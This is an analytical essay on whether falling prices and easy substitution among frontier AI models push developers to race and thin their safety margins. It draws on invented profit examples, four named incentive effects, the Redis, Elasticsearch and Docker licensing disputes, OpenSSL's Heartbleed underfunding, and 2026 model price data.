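# Does the commoditization of frontier AI models intensify the race and thin safety margins?

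## What commoditization means for an AI developer, and why its effect on safety is disputed

Commoditization happens when buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that sellers compete mainly on price, as they do with corn and crude oil. Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Investors and policy researchers began to argue over whether they are becoming commodities in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap models that rivalled far more expensive American ones. Something similar has already happened to open software such as the database Redis and the search engine Elasticsearch, after cloud providers began selling it as a managed service, running it for customers and charging by use.

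Commoditization could affect safety because the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also decide how long to test them and when to release them. Safety spending covers the money, computing power, staff and calendar time that a developer gives to making its models safe and testing them. A developer's safety margin is how far its precautions exceed the minimum needed to keep risk acceptable. Its profit margin is the share of revenue left after costs. The dispute is over how a collapse in the profit margin would affect the safety margin. Pressure on profits was a concern in July 2026, when Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* warned that the American labs face many new competitors on products while they still lose money on developing models.

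### How a frontier developer earns and spends money

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), lists the company's sources of income as subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, advertising and commerce that support a free tier, and usage-based access for companies that build the models into their own software. Usage-based access is priced by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. At the end of July 2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Terra model cost $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

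Developers also sell their models through cloud providers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the prospectus for its share sale. All three also compete with Anthropic for users.

The cost of serving customers grows with sales because every answer takes computing power. Training takes an enormous amount of computing power before the first customer pays, and its cost is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Research adds salaries and experiments. Safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests and watching for misuse after release. Some of that work is hard to separate from making a good product, so any figure for safety spending depends on what is counted as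 safety work.

Friar describes the business as a loop in which computing power yields better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power. A fall in prices affects this loop first through revenue.

### Three things the word can mean

People use "commoditization" for at least three developments, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

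Commoditization means, in part, that a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and of Terra by 20 percent. A developer can cut prices and keep its profit margin if its costs fall as fast. OpenAI also reported that its stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent.

Commoditization can also mean that the gap between the leader and its followers shrinks. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) is closer to this meaning, describing a world in which no firm can build and keep a performance advantage over the rest. The gap can hold steady while prices fall. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or sell. The blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) puts the best closed models about six months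 ahead of the best open-weight model, and says the lead has been about that long for several years. OpenAI's July announcement fits this pattern, since it cut prices for Luna and Terra but not for Sol.

Commoditization can also mean that customers switch easily, which is a separate matter, as ordinary business software shows. *Unit economics vs the singularity* notes that sellers of this software typically keep 20 to 30 percent of revenue as operating profit because customers find it impractical to leave. The essay argues that AI developers lack this protection because customers can switch easily and rivals can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a better one. It concludes that developers could end up competing on price if progress slows.

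So two developers with equally good models can both make good profits if their customers can't easily switch. But when one developer is clearly ahead, easy switching, the third kind of commoditization, makes leading more valuable because customers will all go to the leader. Profits are thin across the industry only when followers are close behind, customers can switch freely, and prices fall faster than costs.

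### One invented developer

Gross profit margin is the share of revenue left after deducting the cost of serving customers. Operating profit margin also deducts research, training, staff and sales. If a hypothetical developer with revenue of 100 cuts its price by 30 percent and sells exactly as much as before, its revenue falls to 70.

| | Before | After the price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 |
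| Serving customers | 40 | 40 |
| Gross profit | 60 | 30 |
| Training and research | 50 | 50 |
| Safety | 3 | 3 |
| Other costs | 7 | 7 |
| Operating profit | 0 | −30 |
| Gross profit margin | 60% | 43% |
| Operating profit margin | 0% | −43% |

The gross profit margin still looks respectable after the cut, but the operating loss is 30, ten times the safety budget. Abolishing safety work altogether would only reduce the loss to 27, so the developer needs another way to cover it. What happens to safety depends on who covers the loss and what the developer cuts first.

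Growth might cover the loss. Each unit now brings in 0.70 and costs 0.40 to serve, which leaves 0.30 toward the 60 of other costs, so sales would have to double for the developer to break even. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expressed roughly this hope after DeepSeek's release, when he predicted that use of AI would soar as it got cheaper. Cutting the cost of serving would also help, but a 20 percent saving like the one OpenAI reported would only shrink the loss from 30 to 22.

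Investors could also cover the invented developer's loss. They have covered a far larger one, for the company's size, at OpenAI, which made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to an audited statement relayed by Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. While investors are willing to do this, safety budgets depend only loosely on profits.

If nobody covers the loss, the developer has to cut spending. Halving everything except serving would eliminate the loss but reduce safety spending from 3 to 1.5. Cutting only training and research, from 50 to 20, would also eliminate the loss and keep safety at 3, but it would slow the developer down a great deal.

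Real developers have less freedom than this. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in contracts for computing infrastructure, about 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A company that must pay for its computers anyway will look for savings elsewhere, including in staff and testing time. However, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. This obligation gives directors grounds for protecting a safety budget but does not specify how large that budget should be.

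The table leaves out delaying a release, which may be the most expensive precaution. Suppose a late release costs the invented developer a tenth of its sales. It would lose 6 in gross profit before the price cut and 3 afterwards. The price cut therefore makes delay less expensive, even though it makes testers harder to pay for.

### The two rival answers

The more familiar argument is that collapsing profit margins weaken safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Many of the harms fall on third parties, so the careless firm does not bear all the consequences. Kannegieter adds a concern that has little to do with money. A developer's precautions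 restrain only the people who use its models, so once equally good models are available elsewhere, its safety staff have much less influence over what happens.

Competition and thin profits are different things, and the first part of this argument is about competition. Firms can rush to win even a very profitable market. The effect on safety also depends on who the customers are. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026), in *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, expect governments and businesses to be more averse to risk than consumers, who often cannot judge what they are getting. Where customers do care about safety, competition may even help. In a theoretical model, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competing firms that build products on a language model generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, while the model's provider may invest too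 little because it does not capture the full benefit. The result covers errors such as bad advice to a customer and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

The opposite answer is that commoditization removes the reason to race. Developers are in a race when each gains by reaching a capability before the others and so has a reason to hurry. The prize is the extra profit or power a developer gets from being ahead of its rivals rather than level with them. If rivals catch up at once, the prize is small.

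*How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a LessWrong post, expresses this argument as a simple formula. Let *f(x)* be what a customer would pay per day for a model that cost *x* to train. If the best free open model cost *x* and a company's closed model cost *y*, the company can charge at most *f(y) − f(x)*, the value of the improvement. As an invented example, suppose the company's current model is worth $10 a day to a customer, and the company is deciding whether to build an upgrade that would be worth $13.

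| Value of the free open model | Price without the upgrade | Price with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | $7 | $3 |
| $9 | $1 | $4 | $3 |
| $12 | $0 | $1 | $1 |

The post concludes that when the open model overtakes the company's current one, the upgrade earns less and the company has less reason to build it. The middle row deserves more attention than it gets, because it is probably the worst case for safety. In that row, followers are close behind but haven't caught up. The open model has improved a lot and the company's income has dropped sharply, but the gain from upgrading is unchanged, so the developer has less money and the same reason to hurry.

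Readers of the post raised other doubts. One thought founders are so confident of success that poor prospects would take a long time to slow them down, and that in the meantime they would speed up to stay ahead. Another pointed out that governments do not want models for the revenue. A state that had stopped trying to catch up might start spending heavily once an open release brought its researchers close to the frontier.

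The incentive to race also depends on what developers think they can win. Korinek and Vipra note in a 2024 working paper that, on the most optimistic view of AI's effect on growth, the future rewards may be astronomic, so it makes sense for companies to race. Falling token prices do little to discourage a developer who believes that.

### Four effects

Both answers are partly right, since thin profits and close followers do several things at once. It helps to give the effects separate names.

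The *budget effect* is that thinner profits leave less money for safety. Its strength depends on how patient investors are and what the developer chooses to cut.

The *stake effect* is that a firm that expects little future profit has less to lose from a disaster, and so takes less care. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a company-ending accident by one percentage point. It is worth 10 to a developer that expects 1,000 in future profit, but only 1 to a developer that expects 100. This effect also tends to reduce safety, and it can influence even a developer with plenty of cash. A developer may have more than profit to lose, however. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Nolan reports, that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they feel the company is not living up to it.

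The *prize effect* works in the opposite direction. When being ahead brings a smaller reward, a developer has less reason to hurry and more time to test. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* makes the same argument about states: if the loser of a race can soon steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing does less harm. *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and energy investment, provides some formal support. It finds that the return to building more capable systems can fall when two developers compete on price.

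The final effect is the *crowding effect*, in which cheap copying of capabilities keeps more developers close to the frontier. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* observes that open models have substantially lowered the barriers to entry. A crowded frontier gives each developer more rivals and makes any agreement on precautions harder to reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites an earlier theoretical model in which the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives (the prize effect), and another in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed (the crowding effect). Cheap copying shrinks the prize and draws more developers at the same time, so a policy meant to shrink the prize will tend to crowd the frontier too.

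Three of these effects tend to reduce safety and one tends to improve it, but that one could outweigh the other three. The net effect depends on the size of each, which has to be established from evidence.

That evidence is of several kinds. The histories of open software companies show how a firm behaves when a bigger seller undercuts it, though products such as databases don't pose catastrophic risks. Market data can show how far commoditization has gone. Formal models are used to work out which effect is stronger under given assumptions. Other industries provide examples of accidents that happened under financial pressure, and experiments isolate the effect of competition, but with very small stakes. The conduct of AI developers up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years.

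## What happened to Redis, Elasticsearch, Docker and similar projects

Redis is a database that keeps its data in a computer's working memory, which makes it very fast. Salvatore Sanfilippo started it in 2009 under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code without paying or giving anything back. Fifteen years later, the company that now owns Redis complained that the big cloud providers "commoditize" its investments, and it stopped offering new versions under that licence. People who worry about AI developers' profits often have this story in mind, usually in a simplified form.

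### Redis, from free code to fork and halfway back

The company started out selling a free program that someone else had written. *The race to replace Redis* (Brockmeier, 2024) traces the company to Garantia Data, a startup that began selling hosted Redis in early 2013, while Sanfilippo, the program's author, was developing the code at VMware and then at its spin-off Pivotal. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, added Redis to its ElastiCache service that September. Garantia renamed itself Redis Labs in 2014 and hired Sanfilippo in 2015.

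In 2018 Redis Labs put its add-on modules under a licence that restricted selling them, and promised that the core database would always stay under the BSD licence. It repeated the promise in 2021, when it shortened its name to Redis. By then Sanfilippo had left. RedMonk (2024), an analyst firm that follows software developers, describes the project under him as tightly controlled and highly centralized. A core team of five then took over, including one member from AWS and one from the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba.

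On March 20, 2024, Redis (2024) announced that it would release version 7.4 and all later versions under two "source-available" licences. Anyone could still read the code and use it internally. A cloud provider that wanted to sell it as a managed service would have to sign an agreement with Redis or publish the source code of its whole management system, which no large provider was likely to do. The company said it paid for most of the development, while most commercial sales of Redis went through the largest cloud providers.

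Eight days later the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced Valkey, a fork of the last version of Redis under the BSD licence. A fork is a separate continuation of an open project from a copy of its code. AWS, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed Valkey. RedMonk's *The Post-Valkey World* (2024) found no obvious precedent for a fork that large gaining the support of such large vendors in eight days. Microsoft, another large cloud provider, did not join them. It kept its partnership with Redis and continued to sell the database.

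In May 2025 Redis again became available under an open licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to publish the modifications. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025), the company's chief executive, conceded that the 2024 licence change had hurt relations with outside developers. He also said it had achieved its goal, because AWS and Google now maintained their own fork. That is an odd measure of success, since the 2024 announcement had invited cloud providers to pay for a licence and two of the three biggest chose to maintain a fork instead.

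In January 2026 Redis passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and had 12,000 paying customers, according to company figures in CTech's *Redis passes $300M in annualized recurring revenue*. Six months later it cut about 200 jobs, with the heaviest cuts in research and development. In *CEO Rowan Trollope's organizational announcement to Redis employees*, Trollope (2026) attributed the cuts to AI's effects on customers' needs and the company's own work. He did not mention competition from cloud providers.

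### Why the author of a free program can lose to a reseller

In the comments under LWN's *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license (Redis blog)* (2025), an editor at LWN, a news site about free software, describes the problem facing Redis the company. A business that already runs its systems on AWS and needs a database can switch on Amazon's version, which already works with Amazon's other services and appears on the same monthly bill. To buy from Redis instead, the business has to find the company, negotiate a contract and connect the service to everything else it uses. The editor adds that Amazon's version will probably be cheaper too.

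Suppose, using invented numbers, that a customer will pay up to $100 a month for a hosted database. The company that wrote the software spends $50 on machines and operations, $10 on finding and billing the customer, and $25 on that customer's share of the development cost, so it loses money below $85. A cloud provider runs its own machines for $40, already has the customer and got the software free, so it makes money at any price above $40. If it charges $70, it earns $30, and the software company cannot match that price without losing money. Customers who stay loyal to the software company may not help it much, because it often rents its machines from the same cloud provider.

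The author is vulnerable because somebody has to pay the $25, and the permissive licence lets the rival avoid it. A restrictive licence is meant to close that gap, but it can cover only future versions. The cloud provider can take the last free version and hire its own developers, which raises its costs, but it can spread them over an enormous number of customers. An analyst quoted by TechTarget in 2019 warned that a company whose software a cloud provider decides to fork has "just inherited a very large, highly capitalized competitor."

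Whether a cloud provider pays a project's author or forks the project depends on which is cheaper. Readers of the LWN article pointed to Grafana, a tool for charting how computer systems are running. Microsoft's cloud sells a commercial edition of it under licence from its developer, Grafana Labs. Redis was cheaper to fork because many of the people who understood its code already worked for the cloud providers and their allies.

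### Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies run on their own data, such as product catalogues or server logs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began selling it as a managed service in 2015. In 2018 Elastic, the company that owns Elasticsearch, started mixing proprietary features into the code and promised never to change the licence on the free parts. AWS responded in 2019 with Open Distro, a free package that combined Elasticsearch with AWS's own versions of features such as encryption and access control.

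Elastic broke its promise in January 2021 and moved new versions to restrictive licences from February. It blamed Amazon, saying in *Amazon* that it had been forced to make an incredibly hard decision. The two companies were also fighting a lawsuit over the Elasticsearch trademark, which they settled in February 2022. AWS denied forcing the change and argued in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that Elastic wanted to lock out rivals to build a bigger business. The journalist Hall (2021) was also sceptical of Elastic's explanation, calling the switch a typical move for a company built on open software.

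Amazon created the resulting fork, OpenSearch, from Elasticsearch 7.10.2 in April 2021 (AWS, *Introducing OpenSearch*). For three years it did Elastic little visible harm. RedMonk judged in July 2024 that OpenSearch had real usage but had hardly affected Elasticsearch, mainly because no other large cloud provider had joined the project. Buyers had to choose between a company devoted to search and one of hundreds of projects at AWS.

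Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024. Its founder wrote that the earlier licence change had been painful but had "worked". He said that Amazon was fully invested in its fork, OpenSearch, that customers no longer confused the two products, and that AWS had named Elastic its partner of the year. In September 2024 Amazon transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation.

Redis and Elastic each restricted the licence on their code, cloud providers forked it, and the two companies then reopened it under stricter terms than the original. Each company and the providers that forked its code ended up selling rival products under different names. Neither company got those providers to pay for its code, but each escaped competition from an identical product with its own name on it.

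### Docker lost the layer above

Docker's trouble had a different cause. In March 2013 the company, then called dotCloud, released a tool that packs a program and everything it needs to run into a "container", so that the program behaves the same on a laptop and on a server. Developers adopted containers very quickly, and Docker's format became the standard.

A widely used standard is hard to sell when any company can produce it. Docker helped to found an industry body for container formats in 2015 and later gave away the core component that runs containers. By then, large customers needed orchestration software, which starts, stops and connects thousands of containers across many machines. Docker sold its own system, Swarm, but Google had released a rival, Kubernetes, in 2014 and soon put it under a neutral foundation, where other cloud providers could adopt it without depending on Google.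 In October 2017 Docker gave in and announced that its own products would support Kubernetes.

In November 2019 Docker sold its enterprise business, with about 750 customers, to Mirantis and raised $35 million to start again with what remained, mainly Docker Desktop (a tool developers run on their own machines) and Docker Hub (a public library of containers). A year later it limited free downloads from the Hub. In August 2021 it announced that companies with more than 250 employees or more than $10 million in revenue would have to pay for Desktop. By early 2022 annual recurring revenue had passed $50 million, and investors valued the company at $2.1 billion.

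Value moved from Docker to the layer above it without any cloud provider having to sell a cheaper copy of Docker. Google had good reason to make that layer free, because companies whose programs can run on any cloud can more easily leave Amazon. Docker recovered through the part of its business that still dealt directly with users. Its technology was entirely interchangeable by 2019, but replacing its desktop tool was inconvenient enough for developers that their employers paid for it.

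### Did the clouds take the value?

Cloud providers do not publish revenue for individual services of this kind, so nobody outside them knows how much they earned. The marketing chief of Redis complained about this in ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete with Amazon and Google”*, and described a large American company that had used Redis for years before discovering that it was paying Google for it. The anecdote is plausible and fits the mechanism, but it does not show how much revenue was diverted or how many such customers would ever have bought from Redis.

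The original developers' revenue is easier to find, at least for listed companies. Elastic's revenue was $608 million in the fiscal year that ended in April 2021, almost all of it earned before the new licence could have had any effect. It rose to $1.483 billion in fiscal 2025 (Elastic, 2025) and $1.739 billion the following year (Elastic, 2026). Revenue therefore nearly tripled in five years, even though a competing fork was on the market throughout.

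The licence doesn't explain Elastic's growth. Revenue grew by 42 percent in fiscal 2021, when Amazon could still sell new versions of Elasticsearch, and by 17 percent in each of the last two years. The licence probably didn't cause the slowdown either, since companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. Revenue growth is also a poor guide to profit. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, Elastic still had an operating loss of $12 million under standard accounting rules, an operating margin of minus 3 percent.

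MongoDB, another database company, adopted a restrictive licence in 2018 and met no comparable fork. Brockmeier reports that its revenue rose more than 30 percent to $1.68 billion in what was then its latest fiscal year, though the company was still losing money. HashiCorp, whose Terraform program sets up cloud infrastructure from written instructions, changed its licence in August 2023 and faced a fork, OpenTofu, fifteen days later. IBM still agreed the next year to buy HashiCorp for $6.4 billion, so a fork evidently doesn't rule out a good outcome for the original company's shareholders.

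RedMonk (2024) examined the accounts of listed companies that had relicensed and found no evidence that the change improved their finances, though there were very few companies to examine. Redis is private, so its accounts can't be checked in the same way. Its marketing chief claimed record revenue growth after the 2024 licence change but gave no figures. In a user survey that year by Percona, which sells support for Valkey, 70 percent of respondents who ran Redis were looking for alternatives. The $300 million figure from January 2026 suggests that Redis did not lose a ruinous number of customers, but the company credits that growth largely to demand from AI applications, which is unrelated to licensing.

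The cloud providers probably earned a good deal from software they had paid little to develop, and the companies that wrote it probably grew more slowly than they would have without them. But the providers did not take the value and leave these companies with nothing, as some complain. Users also got a capable database for free, and their gain, which doesn't show up as revenue, may be the largest of all.

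### Who had been writing the code

Cloud providers responded to the charge of free riding by saying that they contributed code. This defense is stronger for Redis than for Elasticsearch.

AWS listed nine proposed changes it had sent to Elasticsearch and more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the free library on which Elasticsearch is built. The second number is more impressive, but Lucene belongs to a foundation, not to Elastic. AWS also counted hundreds of contributions to Redis over four years. The Stack, a technology news site, adds that AWS had increased its open source work because it knew its reputation as a strip miner was hurting it with developers, so the contributions may be both real and self-interested.

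Brockmeier looked at who had made the 967 commits, or individual code changes, to Redis since version 7.0. One engineer at the Chinese company Tencent had made almost a quarter of them. People identifiable as Redis employees had made about a fifth, Amazon employees had made about a twentieth, and a third came from people whose employer was unclear. Redis had outside help, but little of it came from the American cloud companies it complained about most.

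The most careful comparison, *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024), covers Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis, three projects whose owners dropped an open licence and whose users then forked them. For each original and each fork, Foster collected the commits from the public code repository over periods of six months or a year. Foster identified contributors' employers from their profiles, their email addresses and, for the more active ones, manual searches. Foster counted people with at least ten commits in Elasticsearch and its fork, and at least five in the other projects. Foster also measured lines of code added and deleted, since a commit can change one line or ten thousand.

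| Original project | Work done by the owner's staff | Fork | Who worked on the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 96% of added lines in the year before the change and in the year after | OpenSearch | Amazon staff added 80% of lines in the first year and 63% in the year to September 2024 |
| Terraform | 93% of added lines before, 90% after | OpenTofu | 31 people at 11 organizations, none of whom had contributed to Terraform |
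| Redis | 28% of commits before, 74% after | Valkey | 29 people at 10 companies, 18 of whom had contributed to Redis |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors, so the licence change hardly altered who worked on their projects. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors. In the year before the change, twelve outsiders with five or more commits each made 54 percent of all commits. In the six months after it, no outsider made that many. OpenTofu is perhaps more surprising, because people who had never contributed to Terraform took over its code and kept it going.

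Both sides could claim to have done most of the work on Redis, depending on the measure. Outsiders made almost twice as many commits as the company's staff, but the staff added 80 percent of the lines and the regular outsiders 12 percent. A few very large changes inflate the staff's share. Neither count measures how hard the work was, and both mostly leave out reviewing other people's changes, answering questions and planning releases.

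Foster's data end in September 2024, when Valkey was six months old. Valkey has stayed active since then, although new forks often fade after an initial burst of renaming and reorganizing. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) finds that it had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025. Visser's *Community Erosion Post License Change* (2025) reports a wider gap in pull requests, which are proposed changes, with 80 a month for Valkey in 2025 and 42 for Redis. Visser works for Percona, and RedMonk's customers include Amazon, Google and Percona, but the underlying records are public and both sets show more activity in Valkey. Commit counts don't measure how many people use each database.

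### Did security and maintenance suffer?

Accounts of these projects usually cover only the money. For AI, it matters more whether companies under this kind of pressure let their software become less safe. The obvious place to look for a precedent is a project that had almost no funding.

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors, and by 2014 a large part of the web relied on it. On April 7 of that year, researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed in a feature that let two computers check that their connection was still open. One computer sent a short message and stated its length, and the other sent the message back. OpenSSL never checked the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.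 The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote a few days later that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from consulting contracts, though never as much as a million dollars in a year. One person worked on it full time. Some of the world's richest companies relied on the library for security, but each left others to maintain it.

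Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies each pledged $100,000 a year for at least three years. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The computer scientist James Walden found in a 2020 paper that by the end of 2016, commits per month had tripled, the code was markedly simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 further vulnerabilities.

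This is decent evidence that underfunding a project can leave serious flaws undiscovered, and that money helps to find them. It is weaker evidence for the budget effect, in which falling profits reduce spending on safety, because OpenSSL had no profits to lose. It was underfunded because thousands of firms benefited from the work and none had enough reason to pay for it alone. Wealth doesn't guarantee care either. In February 2014, two months before Heartbleed was disclosed, Apple had to fix a mistake in its own encryption code, where a duplicated line had disabled a crucial check.

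In the three commercial cases, no one has documented a decline in security and traced it to competition from cloud providers. Some of what happened suggests the opposite.

When Redis changed its licence, it promised to keep supplying critical security patches for older, freely licensed versions until it released version 9.0. AWS, which Redis had accused of giving too little back, says it wrote the first parts of Redis's support for encrypted connections. The split increased the number of people working on the code. Visser counts 24 contributors to Redis in the four months before the fork, nine of whom stopped contributing. Valkey, the fork, had grown to 49 contributors by late 2025. Some of this work is duplicated, because a flaw in the code the two projects share now has to be fixed in both.

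In October 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed one such flaw, which let attackers take control of Redis servers using small scripts. The flaw received the highest possible severity score. Valkey had inherited it, and both projects released fixes. The faulty code was about 13 years old, so it predates ElastiCache's support for Redis, and competition with Amazon cannot have caused it. A richer company might have found the flaw sooner, but this is a guess.

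At Elastic, competition seems to have improved security. For years the company charged for basic security features such as passwords and encrypted connections, and careless users left many Elasticsearch databases open to anyone on the internet. In March 2019, Amazon's Open Distro offered equivalent features for free, and two months later Elastic stopped charging for its own basic security features. Elastic may have planned to do so anyway, but the timing suggests that Amazon's free alternative made it hard to keep charging.

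Docker had a serious breach in April 2019, during its financial troubles, when an intruder gained access to a database with details of about 190,000 Docker Hub accounts. No public evidence connects the breach to a reduced security budget. It is as consistent with bad luck as with a struggling company neglecting security, since prosperous companies are often breached too.

The lack of documented harm is not very reassuring. Walden warns that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking for them, and OpenSSL would have looked healthy by that measure in March 2014. None of the three companies has published its yearly security spending, so a real decline could have happened without appearing in the public record.

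### What a few well-known cases can settle

These cases became famous because of the disputes over them. Foster counts about 18 projects whose owners have moved from open to restrictive licences since 2018, and finds only two further forks that lasted, both offshoots of the Elastic and HashiCorp disputes. The selection leaves out small companies that closed unnoticed after a cloud provider undercut them, and companies whose software no cloud provider chose to sell. Elastic, MongoDB and Redis all survived, so looking only at companies like them makes this kind of competition seem easier to survive than it is.

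A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Elastic shows that an author's business can survive a giant reseller with a free copy of its software. Redis before 2024 shows that outsiders can do some of the work, and OpenTofu shows that they can maintain a complicated program. But we can't tell from such cases how often an author in this position fails, or how fast Elastic would have grown if Amazon had stayed away. All of these companies were also selling into a market that was growing quickly for other reasons, so they are a poor test of what happens when profits collapse.

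The analogy with AI has an important limit. Redis's licence gave cloud providers the right to sell it, but they sell closed frontier models only by agreement with the developers. Open-weight models are much closer to the Redis case.

The order in which companies under pressure tried different remedies probably does carry over to AI companies. Redis and Elastic first changed the license terms for their software. Docker sold a division, and later restricted free use and charged large firms. These measures brought in money or were expected to, and customers noticed them at once. Skimping on security would have saved far less and been much harder for outsiders to detect, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

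## How far frontier models have become interchangeable, and who earns the money

The company Redis lost sales to cloud providers that resold its code. Closed models are safe from that, so the threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits comes from rival models that do nearly the same job for less. By the second half of 2026 there were many such models, and the two companies were announcing cheaper models within hours of each other.

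### Prices

In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) compiled the two companies' list prices over the summer. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens. An AI agent resends its whole conversation at every step of a task, so developers charge a much lower "cached" rate for text their computers have already processed.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | What changed |
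|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | Same price as GPT-5.5 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | New small model |
| June 30 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Launch offer, permanent from August 10 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.50 | New model |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | Down 80% |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 20 | 0.40 | Down 20% on input and 33% on output, for three months |
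| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 50 | 0.25 | Cached input down 75% from Fable 5 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | New flagship |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | Half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, or less |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Down 20% from Opus 5, cached input down 60% |
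| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | Cached input half that of GPT-6 Sol |

The price of a given level of ability fell sharply, though the list price of the best model did not. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for Sol, the strongest of its June models, and $10 and $50 for Astra in September. But Woolf found Astra about equalled by GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released 26 days later at a fifth of the price. Anthropic took three weeks to match Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5, at 40 percent of the price for new input and output.

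Customers' savings depend heavily on the rate for cached input. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96 to 99 percent of what coding agents spend on tokens, and concludes that the September 1 change made Fable 70 to 75 percent cheaper. That estimate is probably closer to cached input's share of tokens than to its share of spending. If 97 of every 100 tokens are cached input, 2 are new input and 1 is output, a million tokens cost $1.67 on Fable 5 and $0.94 on Fable 5.1, a saving of 44 percent. The same mix makes Opus 5.5 about 43 percent cheaper than Opus 5, close to the 40 percent Anthropic gives.

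These few months are part of a longer decline. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. The range is so wide that the median is not much use for forecasting. Woolf reproduces a finding from Vercel, whose gateway passes software companies' requests to many developers' models, that the average cost per token in October 2026 was 43 percent of the April level. That average also falls when customers move to smaller models, so it doesn't isolate the price of a fixed ability.

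Developers attribute the cuts to efficiency. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited better caching and serving. Competition clearly mattered too. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reports that in mid-July OpenAI's chief executive was considering a 75 percent price cut to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. The cut to Luna two weeks later is hard to explain by costs alone. If the 20 percent saving in serving costs that OpenAI reported applied to Luna, then either Luna had a gross profit margin of at least 75 percent in June or OpenAI was selling it at a loss in August. Woolf points out that at its old price Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

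### The gap behind the leaders

Over eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released strong models at low prices. The newsletter Big Technology reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and that SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding at less than half the price. It expected there to be six or more frontier developers, while investors had counted on two or three.

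Benchmarks can make models look more alike than they are. Opus 5 outscored the much larger Fable 5 on some tests, but users had mixed reactions to it. By Woolf's account, GPT-6 Sol disappointed so many users that OpenAI replaced it within a week. Combining many benchmarks gives a steadier picture. On Epoch AI's combined index, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average in October 2025. The August 2026 estimate cited earlier is longer, at about six months.

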